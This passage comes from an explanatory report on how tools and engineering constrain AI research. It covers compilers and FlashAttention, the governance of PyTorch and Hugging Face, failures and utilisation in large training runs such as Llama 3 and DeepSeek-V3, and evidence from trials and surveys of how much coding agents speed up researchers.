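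The study tested PyTorch 1.12, from 2022, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on a recent version. Google has since continued to work on running PyTorch on TPUs. In 2023 it replaced the software that connects the two, and in December 2025 Reuters reported that it was working with Meta on TorchTPU, a project to make TPUs fully compatible with PyTorch. Google now has a strong commercial reason to fix the failures, because it wants to sell TPUs to outside customers, most of whom use PyTorch.

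### Fast kernels from short programs

The drop in performance that Barham and Isard described in 2019 is now smaller, mainly because compilers have improved. In 2021 OpenAI released Triton, a language for writing kernels. With CUDA, Nvidia's system, a programmer has to decide how thousands of parallel threads share the chip's small, fast memory. With Triton, the programmer writes Python-like code that describes what should happen to one block of data, and the compiler arranges the threads and the memory. OpenAI said fewer than 25 lines of Triton could match the performance of Nvidia's library at an important kind of matrix multiplication.

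PyTorch 2.0, released in March 2023, can generate Triton code automatically. Its `torch.compile` command extracts a graph from an ordinary PyTorch program as it runs, then generates kernels for it. PyTorch's developers tested this on 163 published models. It worked on 93% of them, and training was on average 43% faster on an A100. PyTorch users could thus get much of the speed that early TensorFlow had gained from its graphs while still writing ordinary Python.

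These compilers still had trouble with attention. The fastest attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, are intricate and hard to change. When PyTorch's developers introduced FlexAttention in August 2024, they called researchers' dependence on existing kernels a "software lottery".

FlexAttention reduces this dependence by letting the user change only the part she cares about. Attention gives every pair of words a score, converts the scores into weights and uses the weights to mix information from the words. Suppose the researcher from the first section wants distant words to count for less. She writes a function that receives one score and the positions q and k of the two words:

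```
def penalise_distance(score, batch, head, q, k):
    return score - 0.1 * (q - k)

output = flex_attention(query, key, value, score_mod=penalise_distance)
```

If she then compiles `flex_attention`, PyTorch translates her function into Triton code and inserts it into a ready-made attention kernel, just after the step that calculates each score. Like FlashAttention, the kernel therefore avoids storing the full table of scores. PyTorch also uses automatic differentiation to produce the matching code for training.

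A second kind of function specifies which pairs of tokens to ignore. FlexAttention divides the table of scores into blocks of 128 by 128 and skips any block whose pairs are all ignored. In a text of 32,768 tokens, the table has 65,536 blocks. If each token is compared with only the previous 1,024, the kernel processes about 2,300 of them.

PyTorch's developers reported that FlexAttention ran at about 90% of the speed of FlashAttention-2 when using a model and 85% in the backward pass of training, which is close enough for a fair test of most ideas. FlexAttention also removed an obstacle that had little to do with an idea's merits. Previously, changing one line of mathematics in an attention variant could add weeks of work to implementing it.

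But FlexAttention covers only changes to attention scores. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to replace attention with something quite different, although Triton may still save her some work. A tool like this could even strengthen the bias towards attention by making variations on it easy to try.

### Were the neglected ideas simply worse?

Researchers may have dropped tree networks and capsules because other methods worked better, and the evidence on capsules supports this. In their 2017 paper, Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton reported an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, when the best ordinary networks were below 4%. Slow kernels might explain some of this gap, since they make large networks harder to train and tune. Jindong Gu, Volker Tresp and Han Hu (2021) later compared small networks on the tasks where capsules should have had an advantage,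 such as recognising distorted digits. Ordinary networks did better once they had borrowed a few features from the capsule design. Slow kernels don't easily explain this result, because the networks were small.

Tree networks are a more difficult case, because PyTorch made them easy to write from 2017 on, yet researchers largely abandoned them over the next few years. On a common test that sorts sentences from film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, the best Tree-LSTM scored 88% in 2015. BERT-large scored 94.9% in 2018 without using grammatical trees. But BERT had first trained on billions of words, which was affordable because a transformer processes all the words of a text at once in large matrix multiplications, the operation that graphics processors and TPUs do best. A tree network has to finish the lower branches before it can start on the higher ones. Nobody has given one the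 same training, partly because it would cost so much on existing chips.

Whether one method is worse than another depends on the chip, because researchers judge methods by what they achieve for a given amount of computing. If tree networks could match BERT only on a chip that no one has built, then anyone who had to publish with the chips of 2018 was right to prefer BERT. That preference could still have been a mistake for the field if such a chip would have paid for itself. Hooker's argument is strongest as a claim about the field's long-term choice, which no single researcher makes.

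*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that a hardware lottery can also speed up progress, by concentrating effort on methods that current machines already run well. Its example of a method the field might be neglecting is text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word. That example now looks weaker, because Google demonstrated a text diffusion model in May 2025, and such models usually consist of transformers, so they can use many of the same kernels.

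Researchers can also write the software their ideas need. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop methods for new hardware before it is widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it. A few researchers have done something similar. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. A straightforward version would have been slow on a graphics processor, so they wrote their own kernel. IBM and Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba with attention. An unusual design can therefore succeed, but Dao had already created FlashAttention and was among the best kernel writers in the field. A researcher with an equally good idea but without that skill might have given up.

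These cases suggest that tools mostly change who can test an idea properly and how soon. The clearest evidence for a lasting effect concerns chips, which take years and tens of millions of dollars to change. Frameworks changed within about three years, once enough researchers had complained about them or stopped using them.

### Who controls the tools

If tools influence research, it matters who decides what they support. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell list indirect control as one reason large companies pay for open-source software. For instance, a company that runs a framework can choose which chips the framework works well on, and Hugging Face could decide whether to support Google's TPUs before another manufacturer's chips.

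Meta controlled PyTorch until 2022. Meta employees made most of the changes, and Osborne and colleagues note that a company in this position can change a project's licence on its own. A chip manufacturer that spent years adapting its products to PyTorch therefore risked Meta later changing the terms or rejecting its code. In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open-source projects.

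*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) summarises a study by Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle of what happened next. The total amount of work on PyTorch did not rise. Meta contributed much less, while companies that use PyTorch, such as cloud providers, contributed about as much as before. Chip manufacturers contributed more, which fits the idea that they had been holding back because Meta was in charge. The manufacturers' work could make it easier for researchers to use chips other than Nvidia's, but a count of contributions doesn't show whether it did. Some of the extra work may have gone into making PyTorch faster on Nvidia's chips, since Nvidia is also a chip manufacturer.

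Hugging Face, by contrast, is an independent company that is becoming part of a chip manufacturer. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it is buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. The announcement is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on research.

Nvidia could not easily cut off access to the existing Transformers library, because the library's licence lets people copy and change the code. But a copy would need new maintainers, because Hugging Face's staff have made most of the changes. The model hub would be harder to replace because it is a service as well as a collection of files. Nvidia could also influence researchers without restricting access, by releasing fast kernels and well-tested code for its chips months before other manufacturers' chips had them. Those manufacturers could write the missing code themselves,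 but they would have to ask a direct competitor to accept it. They had depended on Meta for PyTorch before 2022, but Meta bought far more chips than it made.

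## How much does engineering limit the training of the largest models?

An idea that works on one chip has to work on thousands before it can be used in a leading model, and the leading laboratories write much of the software for this themselves. If that software is poor, the chips spend most of their time waiting for data or for one another. Engineering could therefore limit the training of the largest models even at a company with plenty of chips and good ideas.

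### Why a company can't simply add chips

One obstacle is memory. The largest version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Ordinary training needs 16 bytes per weight, or about 6,500 gigabytes in total. Meta used Nvidia's H100 processors, which hold 80 gigabytes each, so storing the model alone would take 81 of them, with no room for the text it was learning from.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's engineers divided the work among up to 16,384 processors. They cut each large matrix into eight parts, one for each processor in a server (tensor parallelism). They spread the model's layers over 16 servers, with each server passing its results to the next (pipeline parallelism). One copy of the model therefore took up 8 × 16 = 128 processors, and they ran 128 copies side by side on different texts (data parallelism). When they later trained the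 model on very long texts, they also split each text into parts (context parallelism).

Each of these divisions requires processors to exchange data. Processors that share a matrix have to combine results in every layer, so Meta kept them inside one server, where the links are fastest. Delays matter less when copies of the model exchange data, so the copies can be farther apart.

An assembly line also leaves processors idle while it fills up and empties. As a fraction of the working time, this idle time is

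(P − 1) / (V × M)

where P is the number of stages in the line, M is the number of small batches that pass through it, and V is the number of separate pieces of the model on each processor. With 16 stages, 16 batches and one piece each, the fraction is 15/16, so the processors are idle for nearly half of the total time. With eight smaller pieces on each processor, it falls to 15/128, or 12%, but the processors have to communicate more often.

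Adding chips makes all this harder. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, it kept the same number of tokens in each training step, so each copy of the model had half as many texts to process per step. Each chip slowed from 430 trillion operations a second to 400, so twice as many chips did only 1.86 times as much work. Meta could have put more text in each step, but beyond a certain size, larger steps improve a model little for the extra computing they require.

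### Raising utilisation from 20% to 40%

Engineers usually judge a training system by its model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = model operations per second / (number of chips × top speed of each chip)

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out the derivatives. MFU counts only these operations, so it leaves out any calculations a chip repeats to save memory.

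Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second, and wants to train a model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At an MFU of 20%, the cluster does 2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and finishes in 10 million seconds, or 116 days. At 40%, it finishes in 58 days. To finish in 58 days without better software, the company would need another 10,000 chips, which would cost $300 million at an assumed $30,000 each.

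But the company can't keep doubling its MFU. A second doubling would take it to 80%, which looks unattainable for a large run, and a third is impossible. Meta's MFU for Llama 3 was between 38% and 43%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 55.2% for MegaScale, a system that the Chinese company ByteDance ran on 12,288 processors. A laboratory that went from 40% to 55% would gain a factor of 1.38.

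People also use "utilisation" to mean the share of time a processor is busy at all. This measure is more lenient because a processor waiting for its own memory still counts as busy. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on training with 504 processors, cites a median of about 52% on this measure in Microsoft's clusters. It attributes low utilisation to rigid chip allocation and cautious operating practices, which faster kernels wouldn't change.

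### How FlashAttention avoids moving data

FlashAttention raised utilisation by reducing the time that processors spend moving data. Newer versions have replaced the original but still use the same method.

For a text of N tokens, the attention scores form a table of N × N numbers. A function called softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The processor then uses these weights to average the tokens' values, which are the information each token passes on.

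*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compares the slow and fast memories of Nvidia's A100, then a leading chip. Its main memory moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. The 108 small memories beside its arithmetic units together move about 19 terabytes a second, but each holds only 192 kilobytes. Ordinary attention code writes the table of attention scores to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back for the last step.

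One of their tests used GPT-2 medium on 64 texts of 1,024 tokens. The model has 16 attention heads, so each layer produces 1,024 tables of about a million entries each, or 2.1 gigabytes in total at two bytes per entry. Moving that much data four times takes 4 to 6 milliseconds. The multiplications would take less than 1 millisecond at the chip's top speed.

FlashAttention avoids most of this traffic by working through the table one block at a time in fast memory. Softmax makes this difficult. The weight of token j is

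e^(score of j) / (sum of e^score over the whole row)

and the kernel doesn't have the sum until it reaches the last block.

The solution is to keep two running totals and divide at the end. Suppose a row has four scores whose exponentials are 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the tokens' values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The right answer is

(1×10 + 3×20 + 4×30 + 2×40) / (1 + 3 + 4 + 2) = 270 / 10 = 27

If the kernel handles two tokens at a time, the first block gives 70 for the upper total and 4 for the lower one. The second block adds 200 and 6, which brings the totals to 270 and 10. Dividing 270 by 10 gives 27 again, although the kernel never held more than two scores at once.

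In practice, scores can be so large that their exponentials overflow, so the kernel subtracts the largest score so far, m, before taking each exponential. If a later block contains a larger score m′, the kernel multiplies the old totals by e^(m − m′) to put them on the same scale as the new ones.

Training needs the attention weights a second time, to calculate derivatives. FlashAttention recalculates the weights block by block instead of storing them. In the GPT-2 test this meant 13% more arithmetic, but traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4, and attention ran 5.7 times faster, taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

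The speed-up for a whole training run depended on how well tuned the existing code was. The threefold speed-up for GPT-2 was over widely used public code. BERT-large trained only 15% faster than the record in MLPerf, an industry speed contest whose entrants had already tuned their programs heavily.

FlashAttention also made new experiments possible, because its memory use grows linearly with input length rather than quadratically. Dao and colleagues used it to train the first transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a test with inputs about 16,000 tokens long, where it scored 61.4%. Engineering had been part of the obstacle to studying long inputs in 2022.

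The current version, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026), is designed for Nvidia's B200, which multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but calculates exponentials no faster. For one block of typical size, the multiplications would take about 2,048 clock cycles on an H100 and the exponentials 1,024. On a B200, each takes 1,024. The new kernel therefore calculates some exponentials on other arithmetic units, using polynomial approximations. It runs up to 1.3 times faster than Nvidia's own library and reaches 71% of the chip's top speed.

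Because the kernel already runs at 71% of the chip's maximum speed, rewriting it could make it at most 1.4 times faster on that chip with the same number format. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), a draft from September, reports an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 across 24 settings, though one of the four types of calculation tested became 1.5% slower. But much of the work on kernels has to be redone for each generation of chips. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that FlashAttention's gains depend on particular hardware, and that older processors can't use some of the later improvements at all.

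### From OPT-175B to Llama 3

Meta trained its earlier model OPT-175B before most of this engineering existed. The model was built to match GPT-3 and trained on 992 A100s between November 2021 and January 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and estimates that there were more than 70 automatic ones. For each manual restart, the team paused the run, tested for faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The team replaced over 100 machines in two months.

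Some problems were unrelated to hardware. Several times the model's error suddenly grew, and the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained more cautiously. They also tried a simpler training rule, but progress soon stopped and they changed back. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team abandoned one full-scale attempt, run 11, and started again with different settings as run 12. The team had no time to search widely for good settings at that size.

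Meta published the engineers' 114-page logbook. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, compared the model's total computation with the speed Meta reported and estimated that the job ran properly only 52% to 59% of the time.

Llama 3 was trained on over 16 times as many processors, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours. Meta attributes about 78% of the unplanned interruptions to known or suspected hardware faults. Faulty graphics processors caused 148, their main memory caused 72, software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35.

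Six more came from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini training. Such faults are dangerous because the run continues with the wrong numbers.

Yet the Llama 3 run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so each interruption, planned or not, took up at most about 17 minutes on average, including the time to save checkpoints and restart. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work from engineers. Meta achieved this with faster checkpoints and tools that quickly found the faulty processor.

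Without further improvement, this wouldn't have been good enough for a much larger cluster. If each processor failed as often as Llama 3's did, a run on 100,000 processors would stop about every half hour. Losing 17 minutes each time would waste more than half of the cluster's time.

We can estimate how much of Meta's growth in computing came from better utilisation by comparing OPT-175B with Llama 3. Training OPT-175B's 175 billion weights on the scheduled 300 billion tokens takes about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and, according to the programmer Simon Willison, 30.84 million processor-hours.

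| | OPT-175B | Llama 3 405B | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor-hours | 1.33 million | 30.84 million | 23× |
| Top speed of each processor (trillion operations a second) | 312 | 989 | 3.2× |
| Share of top speed used, including stoppages | 21% | 35% | 1.65× |
| Model operations | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 121× |

The estimate for OPT-175B assumes 56 days of training. Higher utilisation accounts for a factor of only 1.65 in the 121-fold increase, and more processor time and faster processors account for the rest. These figures somewhat understate the contribution of engineering, because Meta also needed software that let it use 16,384 processors together. With the software of 2021, a cluster 16 times larger would have wasted much more of its time, so engineering also contributed to the increase in the first row of the table.

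### What made DeepSeek-V3 cheap

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and said the official training run had taken 2.788 million processor-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million. Willison noted that Llama 3 had needed 11 times as many hours. Many people took this as evidence that clever engineering could make up for a shortage of chips.

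DeepSeek carried out most of its V3 model's large multiplications on 8-bit numbers, which its chips can multiply up to twice as fast as 16-bit numbers and move in half the time. The difficulty is that rounding can erase small additions. In the 8-bit format DeepSeek used, the numbers available between 16 and 32 are 16, 18, 20 and so on. If a running total stands at 16 and the program keeps adding 0.5, each sum is rounded back to 16 and the total never changes. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* explains that DeepSeek therefore used a 32-bit format to store the master copy of the weights and to add up results.

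DeepSeek also wrote a schedule called DualPipe so that much of V3's communication ran at the same time as computation. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many small networks called experts. The experts are on different machines, so the tokens have to travel to them and back. DeepSeek reported that this took about as long as the computation. Suppose each takes 10 milliseconds. A processor that computes and then waits for the network needs 20 milliseconds per step, but one that computes on one batch while the network carries another needs only a little more than 10.

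However, neither technique explains most of the difference from Llama 3. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 11 to 12 times fewer than Llama 3. That almost exactly matches the reduction in processor-hours. By the same calculation as in the table, DeepSeek used about 33% of its chips' 16-bit top speed and Meta used 35%. DeepSeek reduced computation mainly through the model's design, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

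The engineering still mattered, because training a mixture-of-experts model requires a lot of communication between chips, and DeepSeek's H800s had slower links than the H100s that American companies could buy. If communication had left the processors idle half the time, the run would have cost nearly twice as much.

The $5.6 million also covers only part of the model's cost. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's statement that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. A company that already had the finished design might repeat the run for about that price, but developing the design would have cost extra.

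### A 23% gain that became 1%

A large improvement in one component can produce a smaller improvement in the whole system, and Google has published a clear example. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. The researchers applied the agent to a kernel that Google used to train Gemini. This kernel divides a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces.

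Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's version made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The time-share formula from the first section, Amdahl's law, lets us work backwards to the kernel's share of the run. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time. If that saved 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken about

0.01 / 0.19 = 5%

of the training time. Even if the kernel had taken no time at all, the run would have been only about 5% shorter.

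A 1% saving is still valuable on a large run. On a cluster of 16,384 chips, it is equivalent to adding about 165 chips. But halving the training time would take 69 successive 1% cuts, and Google's engineers had presumably made the easier ones already. AlphaEvolve also improved a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%, but Google DeepMind does not report the effect on total training time.

Programs that engineers have spent less time optimizing may have more room for speedups. Google DeepMind (2026) says that Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, used AlphaEvolve to train and run its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. This is a company's claim about a customer, and it gives no details of the original program. A fourfold gain is more plausible for Schrödinger's models than for Gemini, because a specialist team had already been working on Gemini's kernels for years.

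AlphaEvolve reduced the work on such a kernel from weeks of an expert's time to days of automated experiments. If kernel experts are scarce, this saving may matter more to Google than the 1%, because it frees them to work on other problems.

### A scarce skill or a one-off gain?

Some people think this kind of engineering is what separates the leading laboratories from the rest. In its article on DeepSeek-V3, Interconnects estimated that only three to five other laboratories had done many of DeepSeek's optimisations well. *AVO* (2026), which describes another system for automatic code improvement, says that improving on FlashAttention-4 takes deep knowledge of the hardware and repeated debugging and measurement. Few people have that knowledge, and hiring them takes longer than renting chips.

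The published cases probably understate the harm of lacking this skill. Meta and DeepSeek wrote about runs that eventually worked. A company that wasted three months on a failing cluster has little reason to publish that.

But the skill also spreads, since FlashAttention's code is public and DeepSeek described its methods in detail. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a technical report on a family of Portuguese language models, describes a training system built from PyTorch, Hugging Face Transformers, FlashAttention-2 and ready-made Triton kernels. The project trained its models on a University of Bonn cluster. In tests with a 7-billion-weight model, speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, from 16 A100s to 256. At 256, each chip did 144 trillion operations a second, or 46% of its top speed. Meta had reported 147 trillion for OPT-175B, on about four times as many chips.

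This suggests that good utilisation on a few hundred chips no longer requires a leading laboratory's engineers. It doesn't show that a university could have trained Llama 3, because training on 16,384 chips is far harder than training on one cluster of 256. People can also learn about larger systems from public lectures. For *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, an August 2026 lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Foreman (2026) planned half an hour on getting a run started and an hour on keeping it going to the end.

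The other view is that engineering gives a one-off gain with a limit, while the long-term trend comes from more computing power and better ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. Because this figure measures time, faster kernels may account for some of the reduction, but not most of it. Even raising utilisation from 10% to 60% would explain only a factor of 6, leaving a factor of about 117 unexplained.

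The gains from smaller number formats are limited too. Going from 16 bits to 8 can double a chip's top speed, and going from 8 to 4 can double it again, but few bits are left to remove after that. Reliability has even less room to improve. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a ByteDance run on 9,600 processors that spent 97% of three months on useful training, so a perfectly reliable system could have gained only another 3%.

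If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a laboratory that raised its MFU from 40% to 55% would gain the equivalent of about four months of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between the best open-weight and closed models is about the same length. Engineering can therefore decide which of two similar companies is ahead at a given time, even though it contributes little to the trend over several years.

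Engineers also have to keep working to stay near the ceiling, because larger clusters fail more often and new chips make old kernels inefficient. The leading laboratories have published little about how close their current clusters come to it. If one of them were using only 20% of the capacity of 100,000 chips, better software could double its effective computing power, as in the example with 10,000. At 50%, it would gain much more from buying chips or finding a better algorithm than from improving its software.

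## Has AI-written code made AI research faster?

Most of the code in AI research is easier to write than a kernel like FlashAttention, and AI systems now write a growing share of it. A coding agent is a language model that can read a project's files, edit them, run the program and correct its own mistakes. Anthropic released an early one, Claude Code, in February 2025. If programming labour was the main limit on AI research, coding agents should help individual researchers get more done, and new models should eventually improve faster.

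### How researchers spent their time before coding agents

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers from companies, universities and non-profits for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. All eight said that coding and debugging were important and took a lot of time. Six stressed ideas and planning, but described these as a relatively small part of a project. Engineering remained a core part of their work even as they became more senior.

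Owen also showed them tasks that an AI might one day do. One task, which closely resembles the experiment in the first section, is to replace a model's attention with a sparse version, which compares only some pairs of words, then fine-tune the model and test it. A researcher who had spent at least a month programming such variants said an AI able to do this would automate 60% of their time. Another expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six of the eight thought an AI that succeeded at such tasks would take over a substantial share of their hours, and their descriptions suggested about half.

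By Amdahl's law, eliminating half of a project's time would make the project at most twice as fast. The gain would be smaller for researchers who already wrote code while other experiments were running. Six of the eight doubted that AI would reach this level in the near future, and one called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% within five years an extremely optimistic upper bound.

Little newer evidence shows how researchers divide their time. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading laboratory into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the work with little or no human involvement). The ratings are the judgement of Epoch AI's staff and don't show how long each task takes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies record how their researchers spend their time. Without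 such records, any estimate of how much coding slowed research before 2025 relies on a few interviews.

### Trials with and without AI

Researchers use the term "uplift" for the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a person's speed or output. An uplift of 2 means that someone works twice as fast or produces twice as much. In early 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of uplift. It paid 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed that it had cut their time by about 20%.

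This result is a poor guide to the present, because the trial took place when coding agents were new and much weaker. It was also hard for AI to help on these projects, because the programmers knew the code better than any model did and the projects had high standards. A researcher writing a short program for one experiment may gain more.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones.

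| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taking 18% less time means working 1.22 times as fast. But both intervals in the second trial include no effect, and Becker and colleagues think the results are unreliable and probably understate the speedup. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

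If programmers withhold even a few tasks from a trial, it can miss a large effect. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten tasks take 120 hours by hand and 84 with AI, a saving of 30%. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial finds no saving. One participant described avoiding such tasks because they feared having to spend 20 hours on something that AI could finish in two.

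Another difficulty was that some programmers ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

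The pilot is much closer to AI research than the earlier trials, and a gain of 1.8 between two models released a few months apart is large. But because every participant had AI, the pilot doesn't show how much faster they were than people working without AI. The task also suits agents unusually well because a script's running time is quick to measure, so an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that help. Finding out whether a new training method improves a large model takes longer and costs far more per attempt.

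### Why researchers report larger gains

Surveys suggest much more uplift than the trials do. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2, when METR asked about the value of respondents' work, for example how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them. On one of these questions, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

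Anthropic's staff have reported higher figures. The company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April 2026, gave a productivity gain of roughly fourfold. According to METR, that figure came from a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. By October, staff voting informally on Slack had put the gain from the latest model at up to twelvefold, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered those votes very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

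Such answers are hard to trust, partly because people have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. The programmers in the first trial got this wrong by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who knew about that mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

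The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and heavy AI users may have been more willing to answer questions about AI.

Even when people accurately report how much faster they work with AI, the figure can overstate how much more they produce, because they choose different tasks once AI makes some quicker. A note by METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people would have done without AI, on the tasks they now do, and in the value of their work.

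Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours a day writing code and four hours reading, planning and interpreting results. AI makes her four times as fast at coding but no faster at anything else. The old day's work now takes 1 + 4 = 5 hours, so her uplift on the old tasks is 8/5, or 1.6. She spends the other three hours having an agent build interactive charts of her data, which would have taken 12 hours by hand. Without AI, her new day's work would have taken 8 + 12 = 20 hours, so her uplift on the new tasks is 20/8, or 2.5.

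How much more she achieves depends on how valuable the charts are. Her uplift in value is 1.7 if they add 70% to the value of her day's work, but only 1.1 if they add 10%. She could truthfully say in either case that AI makes her work 2.5 times as fast. The higher uplift is more likely if she could have spent the three hours on more of her old work, since she would then have had a good reason to choose the charts instead. But a researcher waiting for results may have nothing more valuable to program.

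The same problem affects estimates based on records of people's work. METR (2026) used Claude Code transcripts to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff had saved in January. The estimates ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold on the tasks where they used the agent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on true uplift, because people whose chosen tasks go ten times faster with AI don't necessarily create ten times as much value.

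### What the laboratories count

AI companies can measure changes that outsiders can't, but they choose what to count and what to publish. They also sell coding agents, so reporting large numbers helps their marketing.

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its shared programs in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 statement by Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code. These shares show that engineers have changed how they work, but supervising an agent may take at least as long as typing the code.

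The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this implies a large gain in research. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, then applies several standard economic models, all of which give a more than twofold uplift for Anthropic's researchers from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

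A simplified calculation shows why the first assumption matters. It assumes that research output rises with the cube root of the amount of useful code, while everything else stays the same. If eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code, research output doubles. But if agents need twice as many lines to do the same job, there is only four times as much useful code, and output rises only 1.59 times. If three-quarters of the code adds nothing, output rises 1.26 times. Agents often write long programs and many tests, so the number of lines could easily have grown faster than the amount of useful code.

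In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, the R&D Automation Index, and reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. On Epoch AI's similar scale, an AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the ratings might be too generous to Claude.

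A share of tasks is also hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude's 26% of tasks had previously taken 26% of the company's time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The real figure could be higher because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or lower because supervising Claude takes time.

OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern." It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Cunningham and colleagues quote an earlier OpenAI statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds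 them valuable, but the starting share is unknown, so the share could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

Anthropic has also compared Claude with its researchers at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. If the test is representative, agents now help with more than engineering, and any recent speed-up in research would be weaker evidence of how much engineering had been holding it back.

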